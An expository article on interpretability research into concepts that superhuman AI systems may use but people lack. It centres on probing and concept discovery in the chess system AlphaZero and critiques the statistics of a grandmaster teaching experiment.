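# Superhuman AI Systems and Concepts Outside the Human Vocabulary

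## Concepts, named concept layers and the chess system AlphaZero

Some AI systems do a task better than any person can. The best-known examples play board games. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. It is easy to check that such a system is better, because it wins, but it is much harder to find out what it has learned that lets it win. It may partly rely on ideas for which people have no word. Such ideas would be a problem for players who want to learn from the machine, and for researchers who want to understand and control AI systems, because most of the researchers' methods describe a model in terms that people already use.

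Such an idea is usually called a concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It must help to solve some task and contain nothing irrelevant. The paper's example is a beak. Someone who has grasped what a beak is can find the beaks on birds and pass the idea on to another person or AI system.

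### Activations, concept vectors and probes

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. For each input, every layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of birds by species has a layer with only three numbers. (Real layers are far larger. One that Schut and colleagues study in the chess system AlphaZero has 16,384.) A photo of a hawk gives 3, 1, 0 and a photo of a sparrow gives 0, 1, 2. Nothing in the network labels these numbers, but someone who compares many photos might notice that photos of birds with hooked beaks tend to give a high first number and a low third one.

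The list 1, 0, −1 captures that pattern. Multiplying it with the activations entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score of 3 for the hawk and −2 for the sparrow. Such a list is a concept vector, a direction in activation space along which inputs score higher when the concept is present.

Researchers usually find a direction like this by training a probe. They label a large set of photos as hooked or not hooked, run them through the finished network, and fit a small function that predicts the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe does well on photos it has not seen, the layer carries the information in a form that a simple function can read.

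McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the system for well over a hundred human chess concepts. For the bishop pair, for example, a short function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise, and the probe has to predict that value from AlphaZero's activations. The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part.

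A good probe score is still only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A probe might detect hooked beaks from something the bird network computes but never uses to pick the species. A linear probe will also miss a concept that does not lie along a single direction. Schut and colleagues call the assumption of linearity strong, though they point to a surprising amount of evidence in its favor. A more basic limit for this subject is that somebody has to write the labels before anyone can train the probe, so a probe for hooked beaks requires a person who already has the idea of a hooked beak. Probing alone therefore cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of, though it can confirm that a model shares a human one.

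### Bird identification with named concepts

Researchers can build human concepts into a network instead of looking for them after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part of a concept bottleneck model, g, takes a photo x and predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as wing color and beak shape. The second part, f, receives only that list and predicts the species, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The layer between the two parts is a named concept layer. It has one unit for each concept, and training pushes each unit to match labels that people supplied.

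Koh and colleagues tested this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts. Their best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network of similar design. When they trained the two parts separately, the error rose to 24.0%. So forcing every prediction through named concepts reduced accuracy on this task, but not by much. The concepts were easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong.

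The design also allows interventions, in which a person sets a concept's value by hand to see how the prediction changes or to correct it. If the model has mistaken a black wing for a brown one, a birder can change that entry, and the species prediction changes with it. Koh and colleagues simulated this with knee x-rays, where the model predicts ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten predicted signs with radiologists' readings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With a probe, even one that predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept.

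All of this assumes that the list of concepts is good enough for the task. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) provides a small example. In its experiment, people had to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow, and unaided they were right 73% of the time. The model that assisted them had a bottleneck of six concepts. The researchers chose these from the same 112 attributes, keeping only those that differ between the two species and dropping any that seemed too subjective, such as the main color of the body.

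Two species could agree on all 112 attributes yet differ in something no birder has named, perhaps a proportion that only shows up across thousands of photos. If each unit in the layer carries exactly what its name means, both birds produce the same list, so f has to give the same answer for both, and more training can't change that. An ordinary network, free to use whatever is in the photos, might separate them easily.

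*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a model that has to classify reptiles without a concept for scales lacks information it needs. The values of the named concepts often carry some of the missing information, an effect researchers call leakage. Someone could add scales to the list, since they have a name, but it is harder to deal with a concept that no one is in a position to add.

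### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, a Google researcher who worked on several of these studies, pictures this as two overlapping circles. One circle, H, holds people's concepts and knowledge and the abilities these give them. The other, M, holds the same things for a machine. The bishop pair lies in the overlap, while some human concepts lie outside M. The part of M outside H, called M minus H, holds the concepts that a model uses and people do not yet have.

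Kim's 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference, is the usual reference for the picture. In its abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, Kim sets the goal of a language "that will enable us to learn from and be inspired by AI". Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has instead tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap. This fairly describes probes and named concept layers, since both start from a list of concepts that people wrote.

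The boundaries between human and machine concepts are less sharp than the circles in the drawing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem shared will differ on careful inspection. A model's concept of sentiment, or of high-quality code, may overlap with the human one without matching it. H also depends on which people are included, and for superhuman systems it makes sense to use the best experts.

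The standard motivating example for M minus H is one move in a game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, who almost all agreed that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had earlier beaten 5–0, wrote for Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". According to AIhub's *ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim also used the move in the keynote as an example of a decision one would like to be able to ask the machine about.

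Move 37 is weaker evidence of machine-only concepts than its fame suggests, because a concept is reusable and this was a single move. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind the move, and that this concept is yet to be understood. The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how odd the move looked by the standards of human play, but it doesn't explain how AlphaGo came to prefer it. A long enough search can find a good, odd move without any new concept. Move 37 is a reason to look for machine-only concepts, but it does not establish that any exist.

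Discussions of such cases also tend to run together three different claims:

1. People lack a word for the concept.
2. People lack the concept itself, but could learn it.
3. People could not learn it at all.

The mildest problem is a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness that sometimes includes friendship. An English speaker can understand the idea from a sentence or two but has no short way to refer to it. A neologism, or new word, solves this problem.

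People who lack a concept need to be taught it, because a word alone does not convey it. Go players have used the label "move 37" for ten years and still cannot say what idea lies behind the move. A player can also learn an idea from examples without ever naming it. Whether a concept can be learned depends partly on who is learning it. Schut and colleagues use psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. They chose to teach top chess grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to fall within that zone for them. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts in that experiment as "alien, but learnable".

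The claim that some concepts are entirely beyond people is the hardest to support. Hewitt and colleagues suggest one candidate, adversarial examples, which are inputs where a seemingly meaningless change, such as one stray word in a prompt, drastically alters the model's behavior. They doubt that people will ever be able to reason about these inputs. They may be right, but failing to teach people a concept would not prove that it is beyond them, since the teaching may have been poor or the students not strong enough.

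### How AlphaZero plays chess

The chess experiments all concern AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a more general successor to its Go programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games to learn from. If its activations contain something like king safety, it did not copy that concept from people. This makes AlphaZero a cleaner case than a language model, which has absorbed human concepts from human text. Chess also has an accepted measure of playing strength and a long written tradition, which gives a reasonable estimate of H.

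AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**. It also outputs a single value v, the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

The search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to simulate many continuations from the current position. At each step, the search favors moves that have a high probability according to the network, have led to good values so far, and have not been tried often. It then produces a new set of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it visited each move.

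Training starts from a network with random settings, so the first games are random too. The system plays against itself, choosing its moves by search, and each game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those found by the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Search usually improves on the network's initial move probabilities, so training the network to match the search makes it stronger, and the stronger network then guides a better search. The training uses no human chess knowledge apart from the rules.

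The standard measure of chess strength is the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated D points higher can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 0.64 for a gap of 100 points and 0.91 for a gap of 400. AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuller evaluation in which the system won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. Its average score of 0.57 corresponds to a gap of only about 50 points, because frequent draws at this level keep rating gaps small.

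Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. Computing power alone cannot explain AlphaZero's strength in chess. In the 2018 matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero spends far more computation on each position, but it still beat an opponent that examined a thousand times as many, so its network must be effective at selecting which lines to search. However, AlphaZero searches more than people do. DeepMind estimates that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands. Some of the moves that surprise grandmasters may come only from this larger search, not from concepts that people lack.

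New reasoning and new knowledge are harder to tell apart. Silver and colleagues noted in 2018 that AlphaZero readily gives up pieces early in a game for gains that arrive much later. Every strong player understands sacrifice and long-term compensation. If AlphaZero weighs them in a way that no person does, one could call that a new concept or a new arrangement of two old ones. Schut and colleagues do not try to settle this and treat both as superhuman knowledge, so M minus H, as they use it, includes new connections between familiar ideas. Their method for finding such knowledge starts from AlphaZero's own activations and search, without human labels.

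## Finding concepts in AlphaZero that human games do not show

Before researchers can claim that a concept in AlphaZero is new, they need to know how much of the network familiar chess concepts already cover. McGrath and colleagues studied this using a list of concepts, part of which they took from the code of Stockfish 8. Its programmers had written human chess knowledge into a formula for scoring positions, with terms such as material (the value of the pieces each side has left), mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and various pawn patterns.

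### Human concepts in AlphaZero's layers

McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved at many points during a million training steps. When a concept had a numerical value, they scored its probe by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a test position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0.

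Each of these concepts is a function of the board, so the input already contains all the information needed to compute it. The network can put that information into a form that a simple linear probe can read. Many probes did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, but much better on the trained one. One of the more surprising successes was Stockfish's total score, a single number for which side stands better. McGrath and colleagues could predict it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes also did well on whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen, and on whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Detecting a mate threat requires looking a move ahead, so the network seems to do a little planning before any search begins.

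The probes had difficulty predicting the number of pawns on the same color of square as a bishop at every layer, and for a few concepts the score stayed near zero throughout. AlphaZero may still represent these concepts, because the researchers forced each probe to rely on a small share of the activations. This constraint makes it harder to detect concepts spread over many squares, including many pawn concepts.

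Some of the probes' errors reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction was far more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often as the first half of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. In an average accuracy score, this difference would have looked like ordinary error.

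### Human concepts and AlphaZero's evaluations

To see how these concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression in the other direction and tried to predict the network's value output v from six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance (an adjustment for the mix of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The prediction was

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

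where the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, as AlphaZero does with its own value output. The researchers fitted the weights w afresh for each saved copy of the network. Material and space had weights clearly different from zero by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and only began to matter much at around 32,000. The weight on imbalance ended up close to zero. In a second regression, which used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the values in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a queen nine.

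Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar account by a different method. Before seeing these results, he studied games between copies of the network from different stages of training. He thought the copy from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely. The copy from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. The next improvements he noticed were mostly in king safety.

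The regression identifies which human concepts go along with AlphaZero's evaluations and when they start to do so. Its weights do not show how much of the value output the six concepts explain together, and the paper's main text gives no figure for this, so it is unclear how much of those evaluations falls outside the list. The r² of 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, not how much of the value output the concepts explain.

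For most concepts, the probes improved over AlphaZero's early layers and then leveled off, usually by the tenth. For threats, imbalance, and Stockfish's version of material, they got worse in the later layers of the well-trained network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that these later layers are either selecting moves or computing features outside the set of concepts they tested.

They made a first attempt to look at those features without labels. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks a layer's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, here 36 per layer and 720 in all. Some patterns in the early layers were easy to read, such as one that showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. They could be new concepts, mixtures of familiar ones, or a side effect of setting the number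 of patterns at 36 when the layer has more or fewer. A search for new concepts needs a way to distinguish these possibilities.

### Positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

Schut and colleagues narrow the search to positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network prefer different moves. The versions are 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 0.61 per game against the weaker. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, used 3,974 such positions. The researchers chose them because whatever the network learned late in training should matter there. Late learning is likely to be complex, although people could still have known it for centuries.

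For each position, the researchers run AlphaZero's search and take two kinds of line from it. The chosen line is the sequence of moves that the search rates best. A rejected line is another path through the same search with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. If the two lines are nearly equal on both measures, the researchers drop the pair, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

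They use lines of play because they are looking for concepts that motivate a plan, and such concepts may not be visible in any single position. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1, on White's back row, which would look like a retreat on its own, and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

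### From lines of play to a concept vector

A plan can involve a concept in two ways. The chosen line may increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or it may prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. In the first case, a good concept vector should give higher scores to positions along the chosen line than to positions along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem:

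minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every depth t and every rejected line j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list after t moves of rejected line j. The product v · z is a position's score under v. For a plan that prevents something, the inequality is reversed. If the concept matters only for the side to move, the comparison uses every second position.

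The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimizing it tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which is how the researchers implement the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is also convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally optimal.

A vector of zeros satisfies all the inequalities as written, because it gives every position the same score, and no vector has a smaller norm. The inequalities must therefore require some minimum lead to rule out this useless solution. The example below requires the chosen line to lead by at least 1.

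Suppose the layer has only two activations. After one move the chosen line gives 3, 1 and a rejected line gives 1, 2. After two moves they give 4, 2 and 2, 1. If v = (a, b), the two conditions are

2a − b ≥ 1 and 2a + b ≥ 1

Adding the inequalities gives 4a ≥ 2, so a is at least 0.5. The vector with the smallest norm is therefore (0.5, 0). It gives no weight to the second activation, which was lower on the chosen line after one move but higher after two, and so did not consistently predict AlphaZero's choice.

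Now suppose the search also rejected a second line, which follows the chosen one for a move and then branches to a position with activations 4, 1. The vector (0.5, 0) can't separate this position from the chosen one at 4, 2, because their first activations are the same. The second line adds the condition b ≥ 1, and the smallest vector that satisfies all three conditions is (1, 1).

| Comparison | Chosen line | Rejected line | Lead with (0.5, 0) | Lead with (1, 1) |
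|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rejected line, after one move | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First rejected line, after two moves | 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second rejected line, after two moves | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Schut and colleagues add rejected lines because each new branch rules out some vectors that fitted the earlier comparisons by chance and makes the result less likely to blend several concepts. The lines branch off at successive depths, and the branching stops five steps before the end so that every comparison covers a reasonable stretch of play.

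In a layer of AlphaZero's network, it is easy to find a vector that satisfies every condition, because one position supplies far fewer comparisons than the layer has activations. Such a vector exists as long as none of the differences between chosen and rejected activations is a linear combination of the others. This is true whatever AlphaZero's reason for preferring the line, which might be a tactic that works only in this position. A solution to the optimization problem is therefore only a candidate concept, and the researchers expect many candidates to be familiar concepts or to apply to a single position.

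### Validation on known concepts

Schut and colleagues tested the optimization on concepts people already know, where the right answer is clear. For a concept visible in a single position, the conditions compare positions that people have labeled, and no search is necessary. In the preprint, they report results for layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its move and value outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the vectors scored 0.99 for concepts about which pieces are on the board, between 0.99 and 1.00 for openings, 0.92 for strategic puzzles, and 0.76 for the concepts from Stockfish's formula.

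Stockfish's concepts are probably the hardest to capture because they include judgments, such as how much each threat is worth, and AlphaZero may weigh threats differently. The scores for the other concepts are high enough to show that sparse linear vectors can capture real chess concepts, including strategic ones. But for known concepts, the researchers had many positions that they knew had something in common. Each vector for a possible new concept comes from the lines of one position, and nobody knows beforehand whether any other position shares the idea. The validation therefore supports the use of sparse linear vectors more than it supports any particular candidate, so the researchers need other ways to check the candidates.

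### The teachability filter

A concept is defined as a reusable unit of knowledge, so studying some positions that involve a real concept should help with others that involve it. Schut and colleagues use this as their first filter, testing candidates on a weaker copy of AlphaZero before they involve any people.

The researchers first collect prototypes, positions that exemplify the candidate concept. For each position in a large set, they run AlphaZero's search, take a chosen line and a rejected one, and check whether the chosen line scores higher on the candidate vector at every depth. The positions that pass are the prototypes, which they split randomly into training and test sets.

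They then need a student that can play chess but has not yet learned the concept. They compare AlphaZero's saved copies, or checkpoints, with the fully trained network, which acts as the teacher. The student is the latest checkpoint whose top move matches the teacher's on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.

The student trains on the training prototypes by minimizing

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

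summed over the positions x. Each π is a list of move probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The student thus learns to copy the teacher's move preferences without ever seeing the concept vector. Afterwards the researchers count how often it picks the teacher's move in the test prototypes, which it has not trained on.

A weak player would probably improve after copying a strong one on any set of positions. To control for this, Schut and colleagues also train the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and test both students on prototypes and on random positions. In the examples they show, which use the checkpoint from step 16,000, the student learned to match the teacher on unseen prototypes much faster when it trained on prototypes than when it trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of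 prototypes brought it to a level that AlphaZero took between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

However, the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions. This suggests that prototypes are better training material in general, perhaps because they come from difficult positions with a clear plan. That may also explain some of the gain on the test prototypes. A stricter comparison would train the student on prototypes of a different concept. If it improved as much on the test prototypes, the vector would have selected good training positions without isolating a distinct idea.

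This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing the student. Most candidates presumably failed because even weak checkpoints already found too many of the moves. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many candidates AlphaZero had learned early than of how many could not be taught.

The student is also unusual because it is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same architecture. An idea that transfers easily between them may be much harder for a person, who has to work it out from the moves. A candidate that passes the filter is worth showing to people, but they may still not learn it.

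### The novelty filter

A useful, teachable concept may already be known to humans. To find new ones, Schut and colleagues run 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters through AlphaZero's network. They then compare which directions in activation space each set covers.

Schut and colleagues start by counting the independent directions. This number is called the rank, and they treat it informally as a proxy for the number of concepts. In the bird network from the previous section, a hawk gave 3, 1, 0 and a sparrow gave 0, 1, 2. If a third photo gives 3, 2, 2, it adds no independent direction, because its list is the sum of the other two. The rank for the three photos is therefore two.

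| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than the human games at layer 19, by about 5%, and at layer 23, which is in the part of the network that chooses moves. The researchers therefore look for new concepts in these two layers. At the input (first row), before the network has computed anything, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than the human ones. This is evidence against explaining the higher ranks by the length of AlphaZero's games. Longer games might contain a greater variety of positions, but that would raise the rank in every layer.

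The filter itself tests each candidate vector separately. For each set of games, the researchers use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds a set of perpendicular directions describing the data and orders them by how much of it they account for. These directions, called basis vectors, have to span activation space. In other words, each must be a list with one number per activation, like the concept vector that it helps to rebuild. (The matrix notation in the paper is loose on this point.) If h₁, h₂, … are the basis vectors from human games and a₁, a₂, … those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score of a concept vector v is

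min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Both sums run over the first k basis vectors, and regression finds the coefficients β and γ that bring each sum as close to v as possible. The first term is the error left after reconstructing v from human directions, and the second is the error left after reconstructing it from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct v more accurately.

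Suppose we want to approximate the vector (1, 1) from the earlier example, and the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0.8, 0.6) in AlphaZero's games. With k = 1, the best approximation from human games is (1, 0), with an error of 1. The best approximation from AlphaZero's games is 1.4 times (0.8, 0.6), or (1.12, 0.84), with an error of 0.04. The novelty score is the difference, 0.96. With a second basis vector on each side, both sets cover the whole plane, so both errors and the novelty score fall to zero.

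Since the result depends on k, Schut and colleagues calculate the score for a range of values and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error at every value. They use the same k for both sets of directions, because using all of them would favor AlphaZero's larger set. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

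### From novel directions to novel concepts

The human positions cover 7,857 directions at layer 19, and the difference in rank shows that AlphaZero's positions cover at least 412 directions that the human sample does not. But there is no reason to expect each direction to correspond to one concept. Any small variation that is independent of the rest adds to the rank, even if it is useless for playing chess. A real concept might not add to the rank at all if its vector is a combination of directions that human games already cover.

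AlphaZero's games and human games could also contain different combinations of pieces, even though their input ranks are nearly equal. Input rank measures only how many directions the games cover in a simple encoding of the board. A network's later layers respond to combinations, such as the bishop pair. If AlphaZero's games contain more unusual arrangements, these layers could produce more varied activations without any new idea behind them.

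The novelty score has a related weakness because it is relative. A concept can pass even if human games represent it fairly well, as long as AlphaZero's games represent it slightly better at every k. The comparison may also favor AlphaZero's games, because the candidate vectors come from positions in those games. Applying the filter to familiar concepts, such as king safety, could test for this. If they passed about as often as the candidates, a positive score would be weak evidence of novelty. The main text reports no such test.

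Because the method relies on linear directions, it could miss some machine-only concepts. It also looks for one concept per plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. This second limitation casts more doubt on the concepts the method does find, since a vector might combine two old ideas that happen to work together in the positions studied. The researchers tried to connect one discovered concept to labeled human ones, using a graph of how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. They found links to space and to recapturing pieces, which any club player knows. These links are consistent with the concept being a new way of using old ideas, which the researchers count as new knowledge.

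A vector also comes from one trained network, and another training run might not produce the same concept. McGrath and colleagues found that human concepts developed in much the same way when they retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, but its opening preferences could change completely. In the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin Defense. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different move, which many experts consider equally good. Some of what looks like superhuman knowledge in a single network could be a preference that varies between training runs.

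Inferring what people think from the games they play is harder to justify. AlphaZero's network encodes both sets of positions, so the "human" directions describe how AlphaZero represents positions that people reached, and people may think about those positions quite differently. Players also know ideas that they rarely use. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learns to play optimally, while people play to win against opponents with limited strength, time and energy. A grandmaster may understand a slow, risky plan and still avoid it in a tournament.

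Comparing games can't show whether an idea is missing because players didn't know it, undervalued it or found it impractical. For many years players thought the Berlin Defense slightly worse than the main alternative, and it became fashionable only after Kramnik took it up at the top level. A sample of earlier games would have contained little of it, although players knew the move. They didn't appreciate how good it was or how to play the positions that follow. Asking strong players to solve the prototype positions before and after they see AlphaZero's lines is a more direct way to find out why an idea is missing.

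## Teaching machine concepts to people

Schut and colleagues then tested whether a person could learn any of the concepts that had passed the teachability and novelty filters. Their participants were four chess grandmasters.

### The grandmaster experiment

All four players have held a world title of some kind and are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their scores were published without names attached. Kramnik had already worked with McGrath and colleagues on AlphaZero's development, so at least one of the players knew AlphaZero's style well.

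The experiment had three phases:

1. Each player solved a set of puzzles, choosing a move and writing down the reasoning behind it. Each puzzle was a prototype position for one of the concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again, now with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues give time limits of two hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases. Each concept came with four puzzles in the first phase and four new ones in the third. Three of the players worked on three concepts each, and the other worked on four. No two players shared a concept, so the experiment covered 13 concepts.

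Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, such as sacrifices, but a coach can name the theme. In this experiment, nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what they had in common. A player with 12 puzzles had about five minutes for each one in the learning phase and had to spot three separate ideas among them.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, they marked a matching move wrong if the player's reasoning was incorrect. All four players did better in the third phase than in the first.

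| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

The counts come from the journal version, which lists the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15 but the gain as 6 points. That gain fits a score of 7 of 16, or 44%, instead. Presumably one puzzle was dropped from the count and nobody updated the gain.

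### The uncertainty in the scores

If every puzzle is an independent trial, with success rates p₁ = 0.25 before and p₂ = 0.47 after, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/52 + p₂(1 − p₂)/51 ) ≈ 0.09

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 percentage points. The improvement is probably not just luck, but its true size could be small or very large.

The interval is also too narrow, because the answers come from only four people and each player's answers are likely to be similar. Averaging the four players' gains instead, and treating the players as a sample of similar grandmasters, gives an interval of 1 to 45 points. If the fourth player's missing puzzle counts as a failure, the interval becomes −1 to 46, which includes zero. Much of the evidence comes from the first player, who started with no correct answers. The other three improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of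 39, and a puzzle-by-puzzle interval for them runs from −5 to 38 points.

Schut and colleagues are more confident in the improvement. They compare the phases concept by concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they describe as statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra correct answers over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The least spread-out set of whole-number changes that fits these results and adds up to 11 has five gains of two, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. Even that set has a standard error of 0.32. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the result is much less secure than the reported standard error implies.

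The paper also takes the eight improvements as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts. Four puzzles per phase are too few to separate the concepts people can learn from those they can't. If learning a concept doubled a player's chance of solving one of its puzzles from 25% to 50%, the player would still show no improvement about 34% of the time. If this were true of all 13 concepts, four or five of them would show no improvement on average, and five did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the eight concepts were easier to learn than the other five.

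### Other explanations for the improvement

Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned something other than the concepts. When the researchers taught the earlier checkpoints of AlphaZero, they trained a second copy on random positions to see how much any teaching would help. The human experiment had no such comparison, because all four players saw AlphaZero's lines for the concepts they were later tested on.

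Schut and colleagues raise the most obvious alternative explanation, that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less prone to this than weaker ones because top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but the same players missed three quarters of the puzzles in the first phase, when they could have searched for such ideas too. The missing labels also make priming more likely, because a dozen unsorted examples more easily teach one broad lesson, such as to consider quiet moves and long-term sacrifices, than three or four distinct ones.

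The players had also practiced the format. By the third phase they knew what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, and they had seen the kind of reasoning the researchers were looking for. Because the researchers graded the reasoning as well as the move, this knowledge could raise a player's score even if the player understood the position no better.

Testing players in pairs could separate these effects. Both players would solve puzzles for the same concept, but one would study AlphaZero's lines for that concept and the other its lines for a different one. Priming and practice should help both equally, so any extra improvement by the first player would come from the concept. In the actual study, each player had a different set of concepts because the researchers did not know in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to cover as many as they could.

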